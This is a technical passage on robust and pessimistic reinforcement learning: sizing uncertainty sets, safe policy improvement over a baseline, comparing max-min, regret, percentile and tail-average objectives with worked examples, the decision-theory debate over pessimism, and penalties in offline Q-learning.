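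These experiments measured the gap between the guaranteed return and the best achievable return. A smaller gap makes the guarantee more informative, which may persuade an operator to deploy a policy, but it does not show that the policy is better. The guaranteed return also depends on the prior, and it can be too high if the prior understates a danger.

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates how much credible regions waste. It compares them with sets that protect only the value function in use, and proves that with large samples the credible regions are wider in some directions by a factor of at least

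$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}$$

where the numerator uses the 1 − α quantile of a chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom and the denominator is the same quantile of a standard normal distribution. At α = 0.05 the factor is 2.5 for 10 states and 6.7 for 100.

### Credible sets of whole models

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic Bayesian agent builds its credible set from complete models instead of drawing a ball at each state, and the threshold β controls how many models it includes. In the earlier example, models A, B and C had probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, so only three sets are possible.

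| β | Models in the set | Worst case of waiting | Worst case of the modest action | Worst case of the bold action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | A | 0 | 4 | 10 | Bold action |
| From 0.50 to just under 0.95 | A, B | 0 | 4 | 6 | Bold action |
| 0.95 or more | A, B, C | 0 | −1 | −20 | Wait |

At β = 0.94, models A and B together exceed the threshold, and the agent takes the bold action. At β = 0.95, their total only equals the threshold, so model C is added to the set and the agent waits. The loss from caution jumps from 0 to 6.7. If the rule required a total of "at least β" instead of "more than β", the agent would still act boldly at 0.95.

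No value of β makes the agent choose the modest action, even though that action is best for a designer who can tolerate a loss of 1. Changing the size of the set only switches the agent between full exposure to model C and complete refusal.

New evidence can cause the same jump while β stays fixed. If β is 0.94 and C's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the combined probability of A and B falls to 0.94, C enters the set, and the agent stops acting.

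The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. Suppose we replace A with twenty nearly identical versions, each with a probability of 0.025. Model C, at 0.05, now ranks above all of them and enters the set at any β of 0.45 or more, though the agent's beliefs about the world have barely changed. Designers should therefore merge models that make nearly the same predictions before ranking them.

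### Sweeping the size to find the jumps

Because of such jumps, a designer should test an agent at more than one size. A list of k models gives at most k credible sets, and the designer can run the planner on each. If a radius sets the size, the designer can plan at a coarse grid of sizes and then search between neighbouring sizes that give different policies. At each size, it is worth recording the policy, its worst-case value, its average value, and its value under a few harsh models kept fixed throughout the sweep.

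If waiting has the same value under every model, bisection can find the set size at which an agent starts to wait instead of acting. Enlarging the set never raises a policy's worst-case value, so once waiting is the best choice, it remains the best at every larger size. Switches between two active policies are harder to find, because one can overtake the other, fall behind and overtake it again as the set grows.

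Suppose an action earns 10 if it succeeds and loses 20 if it fails, waiting earns 0, and the estimated failure rate is 0.1. The action's nominal value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. With a radius of ψ, the worst case shifts ψ/2 of probability from success to failure. Each unit shifted lowers the value by 30, so the worst-case value is 7 − 15ψ, which reaches 0 at a radius of about 0.467. Under the standard formula for 10 states and 4 actions, the agent waits after 125 trials and acts after 126, even if the estimated failure rate is the same. The worst-case value rises only slightly as it crosses zero, but the nominal value of the agent's choice jumps from 0 to 7.

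After finding a jump, the designer should look at which model caused it. In the three-model example it is C, so the designer should ask whether C deserves a probability of 0.05 and whether the loss of 20 is realistic. If the uncertainty set is a ball, the designer can take the worst distribution at a radius just beyond the jump and calculate how likely the observed data would be under it. For the machine that survived 100 trials, this calculation would show that a failure rate of 0.26 is absurd. Repeating the sweep on resampled versions of the dataset shows how far the jump moves by chance. If it often crosses the chosen size, then whether the agent acts depends on luck in the data.

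A designer can also misuse a sweep by picking the largest size at which the agent still does what they wanted. The set then depends on the desired behavior, so the stated confidence level no longer applies.

### Setting the radius from observed errors

Several papers from 2026 replace the general inequality with a measurement of how wrong the model's predictions have been. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which assumes nothing about the form of the distribution. In the simplest version of this method, the designer sets aside some recorded transitions, measures the model's error on each, and makes the radius large enough to cover the required share of these errors. With 199 such transitions and a target of 95 per cent, the radius is the 190th smallest error. The paper applies the method to a ball of distributions around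 a learned world model's predictions. The ball's radius limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

The resulting set covers a new transition with at least the chosen probability if the new transition is exchangeable with the recorded ones. This means that their order carries no information. Planning can break this condition because the new policy may visit states that the old policy avoided, where the errors may be larger than the recorded ones. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets for Data-Driven Decision Making* (2026) notes that weighted and adaptive variants can handle changing data, but that their guarantees differ from the ordinary one.

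A single radius may also be too wide in familiar conditions and too narrow in unusual ones. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a radius for each situation, aiming at a high quantile of the forecast error. If the target is the 95 per cent quantile, the training loss penalises each unit by which the radius falls short of the error 19 times as heavily as each unit of excess. Another term penalises large radii. The method then tunes the radius to improve the final decisions. This may make the agent more useful, but the tuned radius may no longer cover 95 per cent of errors, so the designer should measure its coverage again after tuning.

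An uncertainty set can also be defined without a radius. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) builds the set from mixtures of several candidate models, such as one for each pattern of customer demand. The set is small where the candidates agree and large where they differ. This method is easy to explain to an operator, but the candidates' agreement is weak evidence if they all came from the same data or share a mistaken assumption.

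### How much data an agent needs before leaving a baseline

Many agents replace a policy that already works tolerably well, such as a hospital's current treatment rule. Safe policy improvement is the task of using a fixed dataset to find a new policy that, with probability 1 − δ, performs at most a tolerance ζ worse than this baseline. Choosing the size of the uncertainty set then amounts to deciding how many times an action must appear in the data before the agent can depart from the baseline.

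*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed a rule known as SPIBB. If a state–action pair has fewer than N trials, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. It gives the remaining probability to whichever well-sampled action looks best under the nominal model. The agent therefore doesn't have to assume that a rarely tried action would be disastrous.

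The theory asks for a very high threshold. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, rearrange the original guarantee to give

$$N = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2 (1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2 S A\, 2^S}{\delta}$$

where V_max is the largest possible absolute value of a policy. They consider 100 states, 4 actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and 90 per cent confidence. The formula then requires about 100 million trials of each state–action pair before the agent can depart from the baseline there.

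Wienhöft and colleagues lowered the threshold by rewriting each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions. They ask whether the process moves to the first possible next state, then, if not, whether it moves to the second, and so on. Each question has only two answers, so 2^S disappears and the logarithm becomes ln(8S²A²/δ). The requirement falls to about 21 million. A tighter calculation based on the beta distribution still requires more than 10 million, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible in practice. The rewriting is used only in the proof, so users of SPIBB can adopt the new bounds without changing the algorithm.

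In practice, researchers choose N by experiment. Laroche and colleagues used values such as 5, 10 and 20 on a five-by-five grid where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal. At N = 20 and 95 per cent confidence, their theorem permits a loss of about 128 on this task, where no policy can be worth more than 1. The guarantee is therefore uninformative, and the evidence for SPIBB at such thresholds comes from experiments. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) likewise found that the guarantees of such methods become helpful only with huge amounts of data.

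SPIBB did well in tests on the grid, each of which Laroche and colleagues repeated 100,000 times. The baseline had a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. A learner that treated the nominal model as exact improved on the baseline on average, but it sometimes learned disastrous policies because the dataset held only one or two trials of some actions that the baseline rarely took. SPIBB's average over the worst 1 per cent of runs was still above the baseline, except at low thresholds with the smallest datasets. A robust planner with L1 balls did worse than the nominal-model learner. It stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful and its balls were smallest, and did not head for the goal.

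The best threshold N depends on the task and the baseline. In a simulated helicopter task, SPIBB raised average performance with N as low as 1, but improved the worst 10 per cent of runs only once N reached 8. On randomly generated problems with a very poor baseline, the trusting learner did better on average and in its worst runs, and SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets. With a very good baseline, only SPIBB was safe. A designer should therefore measure the baseline's performance before deciding how much evidence to require for departing from it.

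Better use of the data can also bring more actions above the threshold. On the grid, the bounds of Wienhöft and colleagues let SPIBB start improving with about half as much data for the same permitted loss. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool trials from different states and actions that the designer knows share the same unknown probabilities, such as a single slip rate across an icy floor. Pooling cut the data needed more than 100-fold on the grid and in a game of rock-paper-scissors.

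The drawback of pooling is that one bad estimate affects every state and action that shares it. In three of the five test problems, some runs fell below the baseline, and the falls were worse with pooling than without it. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the effect and kept the gain in data efficiency. All the losses stayed within the permitted ζ, but this is a weak test because ζ was large for a 20-round game, at about 41 with the lower threshold and 19 with the higher one. If a round can gain or lose at most 1 point, no two policies can differ by more than 40, so any policy would meet the guarantee at the lower threshold.

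## Choosing what to maximise over the set

A policy has a different value under each model in the uncertainty set, and the agent needs a rule that turns these values into one score. The max-min objective uses only the lowest value. Other rules use more of the values and can lead to a different action with the same set. In the three-model example, models A, B and C have probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The modest action is worth 4, 4 and −1 under A, B and C respectively, the bold action is worth 10, 6 and −20, and waiting is worth 0 under all three.

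| Score given to an action | Wait | Modest | Bold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value under the worst model (max-min) | 0 | −1 | −20 | Wait |
| Half the value under model A plus half the worst case | 0 | 1.5 | −5 | Modest |
| Largest shortfall from the best action under the same model (regret, lower is better) | 10 | 6 | 20 | Modest |
| Smallest gain over a baseline, here waiting | 0 | −1 | −20 | Wait |
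| Value that the action reaches with at least 90% probability (percentile) | 0 | 4 | 6 | Bold |
| Average over the worst 10% of probability | 0 | 1.5 | −7 | Modest |
| Average over all models | 0 | 3.75 | 6.7 | Bold |

### Weighing the best estimate against the worst case

The max-min objective gives the nominal model no special role, although it is the designer's best estimate. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a weighted sum instead:

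$$\max_{\pi}\ \left[\lambda\, V(\pi, \hat m) + (1-\lambda) \min_{m \in U} V(\pi, m)\right]$$

Here m̂ is the nominal model and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The rule reduces to max-min when λ is 0 and uses only the nominal model when λ is 1. If model A is the nominal model, the agent waits when λ is below 0.2, takes the modest action when λ is between 0.2 and 0.76, and takes the bold action when λ is above 0.76.

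The designer doesn't have to choose λ in advance. If only the rewards are uncertain, a variant of linear programming finds the best policies for all weights and so traces the whole trade-off between nominal and worst-case value. Xu and Mannor applied this to a machine whose running cost rises and becomes less certain as it wears, and which the operator can replace at a known cost. The policy that ignored the uncertainty had a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28, compared with 18.76 and 25.68 for the max-min policy. The max-min policy therefore raised the nominal cost by 12 per cent and cut the worst-case cost by 12 per cent. The policies in between often give more protection for each unit of nominal performance lost. When the agent can randomise, the first unit it gives up improves the worst case at least as much as any later one.

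Uncertain transitions make the weighted sum much harder to optimise. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, which uses equal weights, two routes can lead to the same state. There the agent chooses between a certain reward of 5 and an uncertain reward, which is 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. The first route leads to this state under both models, so the uncertain reward is better, with a total of 8 + 4 = 12 against 5 + 5 = 10. The second route leads there only in the worst case, so the certain reward is better, at 5 against 4. The best policy therefore depends on which route the agent took, and planning with this kind of memory can be intractable.

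The weighted sum also sets no limit on harm. If the bold action were worth 60 under model A, its score with equal weights would be 20, and the agent would take it despite the possible loss of 20. A designer with a maximum acceptable loss should use the trade-off curve to find the policy with the best nominal value among those whose worst case stays within that limit. If the limit is 1, that policy is the modest action.

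### Minimising regret

The regret of a policy under a model is the value it gives up compared with the best policy for that model, V*(m). The minimax regret objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{m \in U}\ \left[V^*(m) - V(\pi, m)\right]$$

*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) describes minimax regret as robust but less conservative than max-min. A model under which every action loses 20 adds no regret, so it doesn't affect the choice. Minimax regret guarantees that the policy stays within a known distance of the best one, whichever model in the set is true. The modest action is at most 6 behind the best action. An agent that can randomise can lower the maximum regret from 6 to 4.8 by taking the bold action a fifth of the time and the modest one otherwise.

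This guarantee doesn't limit the loss itself. If the bold action were worth 100 under model A, the maximum regrets would be 100 for waiting, 96 for the modest action and 20 for the bold one. The agent would then choose the bold action however probable model C was.

Regret also depends on which actions are available. Suppose we add a fourth action that gains 12 under C and loses 30 under A and B. Its maximum regret is 40, so the agent doesn't take it. But the best value under C is now 12, which raises the maximum regret to 13 for the modest action and 12 for waiting. The agent switches from the modest action to waiting because of an action it rejects. Designers should therefore remove unrealistic actions before they compute regret.

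Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, proved that minimising the maximum regret is NP-hard even for a single policy and a finite list of models. Rigter and colleagues' method breaks regret into steps. Each action has a gap, the value lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards, and a policy's regret is the expected sum of its gaps. The method then uses dynamic programming to plan against an opponent who picks the worst model at each step. Rigter and colleagues present this as exact for rectangular sets. If the uncertainties are linked, as with the drone's wind, the opponent can combine incompatible models, and the method overestimates the regret. Making the opponent keep the same model for several steps reduces the error but takes more computation.

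Sometimes the agent will learn which model is true just before it acts. A rescue team, for example, may inspect a disaster area before setting out, but it can train for only a few plans. Lutz and colleagues therefore looked for the best small set of policies to prepare. In their tests, regret always fell most when they added a second policy, often to near zero. In the three-model example, an agent that prepared both waiting and the bold action would have no regret under any model.

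### Improving on a baseline

A designer can also build safe policy improvement, the aim of doing no worse than an existing baseline, into the objective itself. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, proposed the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{m \in U}\ \left[V(\pi, m) - V(\pi_B, m)\right]$$

where π_B is the baseline policy. The baseline scores exactly 0, so the best score is never negative. If the uncertainty set contains the true model, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that this property can be desirable in industrial applications.

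Comparing both policies under the same model removes a source of over-conservatism. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, a new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in the first state. Both policies then pass through a state that adds either 10 or −10, depending on the model. The usual test compares the new policy's worst value, −9, with the baseline's best value, 10, and rejects the new policy even though it earns 1 more under both models.

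As with budgeted sets, the best policy may have to randomise, because different changes to the baseline may help under different models. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even for sets that are rectangular by state and action, because a single model determines the values of both policies. Petrik and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the consequences of the baseline's actions are known exactly. The baseline's value is then the same under every model, and the problem reduces to ordinary max-min. The assumption is often reasonable, since the data usually come from running the baseline. In a simulated website task with few samples, this simplification did much better than the other methods, while planning for the nominal model could do significantly worse than the baseline. It also gave the best results in most cases on a battery-trading task. However, the guarantee fails if the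 data on the baseline's actions are poor.

This objective can strongly favour the baseline policy, so the agent is only as safe as that baseline. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) studies treatment choices when hidden factors may have biased the data. It shows that the best rule of this type keeps the baseline decision whenever the range of possible treatment effects includes zero. In the three-model example, the agent keeps whichever action is the baseline. It keeps even the bold action, because under model A switching to the modest action would lose 6 and switching to waiting would lose 10.

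### Percentiles and tail averages

The percentile criterion uses the posterior probabilities. It looks for the highest value y that some policy reaches with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{m}\left[V(\pi, m) \ge y\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes δ as a limit on the chance that the policy falls short of y. This limit is easy to explain to an operator, but it doesn't account for how far short the policy may fall. At δ = 0.10, the agent acts boldly because the bold action is worth at least 6 with 95 per cent probability. It would still act boldly if the loss under model C were 20,000. Once δ drops below 0.05, model C counts in full and the agent waits. As with the credible sets, no value of δ leads the agent to choose the modest action.

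The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports Delage and Mannor's proof that optimising the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general. Planners often approximate it by applying max-min to a set that contains the true model with probability 1 − δ, which again produces the oversized sets described in the previous section. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that the criterion is the same as max-min at 100 per cent confidence.

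A tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), does take the size of the loss into account. It is the average value over the worst share α of the probability:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q_u(\pi)\,du$$

Here q_u(π) is the u-quantile of the policy's value, meaning that the value falls below q_u(π) with probability u. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies this idea to the posterior over models. For the bold action at α = 0.10, half of the tail is model C at −20 and the other half is part of model B at 6, so the average is −7. A very small α gives max-min, and α = 1 gives the plain average. The agent waits if α is below 0.0625, takes the modest action up to about 0.51, and acts boldly above that.

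Tail averages are also less sensitive than the worst case to a single strange prediction. *RCSP* (2026) compares the two for a robot that plans its movements from a sample of possible futures. If the robot judges each command by its worst sampled future, one extreme or noisy sample can make it brake, hesitate or fail to finish its route, even when most plausible futures are safe. Averaging over the worst few samples reduces this effect, but averaging over all the samples can hide a rare danger.

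A tail average over models can still miss risks within a model, because each value is already an average over chance events. If the modest action's value of 4 under model A came from a 96 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 4 per cent chance of losing 140, the scores in the table would not change. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore optimises for the risk from both uncertainty about the model and chance events within it.

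A designer can also take the tail average of regret. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) shows that this can change the decision, because the situations with the lowest values may not be those with the highest regret. The modest action has its lowest value under model C but its highest regret under model A, where the bold action would have earned 6 more. The paper adds that in investing, a tail average of returns concentrates on cases where every asset does badly, so it can lead investors to avoid risky assets altogether.

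### The plain average

An agent that is neutral about risk and trusts its posterior can maximise the average value:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{m} w(m)\, V(\pi, m)$$

where w(m) is the posterior probability of model m. The bold action wins with 6.7. The slot-machine agent that briefly tried the unknown arm used an approximate form of this objective. It offers no protection against the 5 per cent chance of losing 20, and its advice is only as good as the probabilities.

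If the models differ only in their rewards, the designer can average the rewards and solve an ordinary MDP. Averaging the transition probabilities in the same way gives wrong answers. For example, the machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks might have a failure rate of 0 or 0.5, with equal probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is 10 in the first case and 1.8 in the second, an average of 5.9. A model with the average failure rate of 0.25 gives only 3.1. Finding the policy with the best average value is NP-hard even for two equally likely models, according to Grand-Clément, so planners usually have to approximate.

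If every model has a positive weight, the policy with the highest weighted average return is never dominated, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. Max-min can choose a dominated policy. In Grand-Clément's example with two models, one policy earns 1 under both, and another earns 1 under the first and 2 under the second. Max-min ranks them equally because both earn 1 in the worst case.

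### Breaking ties in the worst case

Such ties can make an agent less useful without making it safer. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two ways to reach a rewarding state. The first succeeds with probability ξ on each attempt and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. If ξ is 0, neither ever succeeds, so every policy has the same worst case. A max-min planner may therefore pick the first way, even though the second is better for every other value of ξ.

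A best-effort policy, in their terms, is one that no other policy dominates. Abate and colleagues proved that for sets rectangular by state, at least one max-min policy is also best-effort. Their algorithm finds one as follows:

1. Find all the policies with the best worst case.
2. If there are several, keep those with the highest value under the most favourable model.
3. If ties remain, compare how quickly each policy's value rises as the model moves away from the worst case, and then how slowly it falls as the model moves away from the best case.

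They tested this on grids where a robot could move in each direction by either of two actions. One action had a fixed chance of slipping, and the other was the better choice because its chance of slipping, though uncertain, was never higher than the first's. PRISM, a popular program for analysing MDPs, chose the better action in 85 to 90 per cent of states when the problem file listed it first, but in 21 to 23 per cent when the file listed it second. With step 2 added, PRISM chose it in every state. On the largest grid, with 10,000 states, step 2 increased the running time by about 11 per cent.

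The rule helps only when the tie is exact. The three-model example has no tie, so the agent still waits. If the modest action's worst case were 0, the agent would take it, but at −0.001 it would wait. Breaking ties by the best case can also favour a poor action. Suppose two actions tie in the worst case, one worth 4, 4 and 0 under the three models and the other worth 5, 0 and 0. Step 2 picks the second, although its average is 2.5 and the first's is 3.8. A designer with a posterior can break ties by the average instead, which also yields an undominated policy if every model has a positive probability.

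### Does ignorance justify pessimism?

Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent without reliable probabilities should plan for the worst. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the best-known defence of doing so in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they had a set of probability distributions and ranked each option by its lowest expected utility over that set.

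Gilboa and Schmeidler reject the classical independence axiom, which requires that anyone who prefers f to g also prefers a mixture of f and any third option h to the same mixture of g and h. Suppose one bet pays 100 if model A is true and another pays 100 if it is false. Someone with no idea whether A is true may be indifferent between the bets but prefer to toss a coin to choose between them, because the coin gives an even chance of 100 whether or not A is true. The independence axiom forbids this preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when h has the same payoff in every case, and they add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which favours this kind of hedging.

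Their theorem supports the form of the max-min rule but doesn't determine how large the set should be. Suppose an agent is sure only that model C's probability is between 1 and 25 per cent, with the ratio of A to B fixed. Its lowest expected values are 2.75 for the modest action and about 1.1 for the bold one, so it takes the modest action. If the upper limit were 10 per cent, it would take the bold action, and it would wait only if the limit were above 80 per cent. Planning for the worst single model amounts to allowing every possible assignment of probabilities to the models, including certainty that C is true, which the axioms don't require.

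In 1951 Leonard Savage objected that the max-min rule, which Abraham Wald had introduced into statistics, was too pessimistic. If every action is disastrous under one model, the rule scores every action by that model and ignores large differences between actions under other models. Savage rejected judging actions by their absolute worst case and suggested applying the rule to regret instead. His 1954 theory kept a form of independence, which leads to a single probability distribution and the plain average.

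*Knightian Decision Theory* (Bewley, 1986) drops a different premise, completeness, which is the assumption that a person can rank any two options. Bewley's decision-maker has no preference between two options if each is better under some distributions, and leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every distribution. In the three-model example, an agent that cannot rule out any of the models keeps doing whatever it was doing, as it does with Petrik and colleagues' objective. This is sensible if the status quo is known to be harmless, but uncertainty about the models doesn't make the status quo harmless.

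In *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making*, Savochkin proposes a less rigid use of a default. The decision-maker keeps only the options that guarantee a certain level of utility relative to the default under every plausible distribution. If waiting is the default and a shortfall of 1 is acceptable, this rule removes only the bold action. The designer can then choose the modest action, which has the highest average of those that remain.

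Cole Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism, even when probabilities are unavailable. The issue arises for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. Some of these hypotheses stop making predictions, which leaves part of the probability unassigned. Researchers have often interpreted the missing part as the chance that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that ignorance about what happens next is an equally natural interpretation.

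How an agent interprets the end of its predictions can reverse its decision. In one example, a safe action always pays 1, while a risky action pays 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the predictions each time. The reward at step t has weight 2^−t. If the end of the predictions means death, with no further reward, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. Assuming the worst about an unknown future gives the same values when the lowest possible reward is 0. But if the agent ignores the chance that the predictions end and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, the risky action is worth 2 and the agent prefers it.

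Wyeth thus denies that an agent should assume the worst just because it cannot assign a probability. One reply is that an agent cannot steer what it cannot predict, so unfamiliar situations will usually turn out worse than those it has planned for. But this is a reason to expect mediocre results, a much weaker assumption than the worst case. The case for max-min is stronger when an opponent chooses the conditions, as in computer security.

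### Matching the objective to the stakes

If losses are small, recoverable and spread over many decisions, the plain average is the natural choice, because caution gives up some reward on each decision and prevents little lasting harm. When a loss could be severe and the probabilities are reasonably reliable, a tail average is better, with a share α that reflects how much the designer cares about rare outcomes. If some losses are unacceptable at any plausible probability, the designer should set a floor on the worst case and maximise the average among the policies that meet it.

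Max-min suits situations with an active opponent, or with irreversible harm and no usable probabilities. Even then, the designer should add a tie-breaking rule. A percentile criterion makes sense when all failures are about equally bad, as when a company goes bankrupt whether it misses a payment by a little or a lot. The percentile criterion is a poor choice for physical harm, where the size of the loss matters.

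Minimax regret suits cases where people will compare the agent's results with what was achievable, such as choosing a treatment policy for several types of patient, as long as every possible loss is tolerable. Improvement over a baseline suits cases where the agent replaces a system with an acceptable record.

Scoring the main candidate policies under several objectives is also worthwhile, and takes little effort once their values under each model are known. If the same policy scores best under every objective, the choice of objective doesn't matter. Otherwise, the model responsible for the difference is worth examining as closely as one that causes a jump when the designer varies the size of the set.

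## Setting the penalty for uncertainty when learning from a fixed dataset

An offline learner usually estimates the value of each action and subtracts a penalty that is larger where there is less data, rather than listing the models it considers possible. The designer must make the penalty large enough to keep the learner from picking actions that did well by luck, but small enough that it can do more than repeat what the dataset already contains.

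### Why rarely tried actions look good

Suppose a dataset records ten trials of each of 20 actions, and every action has a 50 per cent chance of success. Any one action has a 17 per cent chance of succeeding at least seven times, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 98 per cent. The action with the highest average will therefore almost always have an observed success rate of at least 70 per cent. Each average is an unbiased estimate, but a learner that selects the highest introduces an upward bias. Trying the chosen action again would soon reveal the mistake, but an offline learner cannot collect more data.

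In tasks with several steps, the error spreads. Many learners estimate a Q-value, Q(s,a), which is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. They set it to the reward plus the discounted value of the highest Q-value estimate in the next state. The highest estimate tends to be too high, and the update carries that error back to earlier states. If the dataset contains no trials of an action, its Q-value is only the neural network's extrapolation. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe how these errors accumulate and push the policy towards unseen actions whose values are overestimated.

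### Lower confidence bounds

Suppose action A has an average reward of 0.5 over 1,000 trials and action B has an average of 0.7 over ten, where each trial pays 0 or 1. For a single average, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

$$b(n) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

The true mean lies within b(n) of the average with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence, b(n) is 0.043 for A and 0.429 for B. A pessimistic learner scores each action by its average minus c × b(n), where c is the penalty coefficient, and chooses the action with the highest score.

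With c = 1, A scores 0.457 and B scores 0.271, so the learner chooses A. The scores are equal when c is 0.2 / (0.429 − 0.043), or about 0.52, and the learner chooses B when c is lower. It would also choose B with c = 1 if there were at least 32 trials of B and the average stayed at 0.7.

Hoeffding's margins, like the standard radius for an uncertainty set, are usually wider than necessary. Halving the penalty reduces the guaranteed confidence to about 20 per cent, but if B's true success rate is 0.5, the average of ten trials falls within half the margin 89 per cent of the time. A coefficient below 1 can therefore be reasonable, though the designer needs a tighter calculation than Hoeffding's to justify it.

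The guarantee for c = 1 takes one line. Let R be the true mean, R̂ the average, â the chosen action and a any other action. If the margins hold for both,

$$R(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat R(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat R(a) - b(a) \;\ge\; R(a) - 2\,b(a)$$

The learner's choice can be worse than a comparison action a by at most twice the margin of a. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* points out that this bound depends only on the uncertainty about a, whereas a learner without a penalty can suffer from the largest error among all the actions. In the example, the choice is at most 0.086 worse than A but may be up to 0.86 worse than B, which is almost no guarantee when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

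With the same margins at the full penalty, an agent that minimises its maximum regret makes the opposite choice and takes B. A's mean lies between 0.457 and 0.543, and B's between 0.271 and 1. A's mean could therefore be as much as 1 − 0.457 = 0.543 below B's, while B's could be at most 0.543 − 0.271 = 0.272 below A's.

Whether the penalty is sensible depends partly on why B has so few trials. If doctors avoided the treatment because they had seen it harm patients, the low count is evidence against it, and pessimism is appropriate. If the treatment is just new, the count is not evidence about its quality. If every success rate for B was equally likely beforehand, then after seven successes in ten trials B has about an 89 per cent chance of being better than A. Its expected success rate is 0.667, so a learner with no penalty makes the better choice on average.

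An optimistic learner adds the margin instead of subtracting it, and would choose B even if its average were only 0.2. This is useful when the agent can try B a few times and drop it, but it is usually a bad choice when the agent has to commit to one action.

### Pessimistic value iteration

*Pessimistic value iteration* applies the same correction at every step of a longer task. It starts with all values at zero and repeats two operations:

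$$\hat Q_k(s,a) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^-_{k-1}(s',a')\right], \qquad Q^-_k(s,a) = \hat Q_k(s,a) - b_k(s,a)$$

The left-hand operation fits a regression to the recorded rewards and next states. The right-hand operation subtracts a margin b, which must be large enough to cover the regression's error for every state and action. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state-action pair, the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times that pair was tried. In a linear model, pairs share features, so a rarely tried pair has a small margin if the data contain many trials of similar pairs.

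If the margins hold, the learned policy π̂ satisfies, for any other policy π over K steps,

$$V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[b_{K-t}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where V is the true value. The expectation follows the path of π, so the bound is small if the margins are small wherever π goes. Uncertainty elsewhere doesn't affect it.

The penalties also add up over time. A penalty of 0.05 at every step lowers a policy's value by up to 0.5 when γ is 0.9 and by up to 5 when γ is 0.99. So a coefficient that works on a short task can stop an agent from acting on a long one.

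*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* notes that such margins are hard to compute for neural networks. A common shortcut is to apply the linear formula to the network's last layer, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning doesn't estimate uncertainty at all. It lowers the Q-values of actions that the learned policy favours and raises those of actions in the dataset. Kim and Oh give its loss as

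$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(Q - \mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q)^2\right] + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

Here D is the dataset, and T^π Q is the usual target, the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the policy's next action. The coefficient α sets the strength of the correction. With a separate Q-value for each pair and the targets held fixed, the minimum is at

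$$Q(s,a) = \text{target}(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where π_D(a|s) is the share of the trials in state s that used action a.

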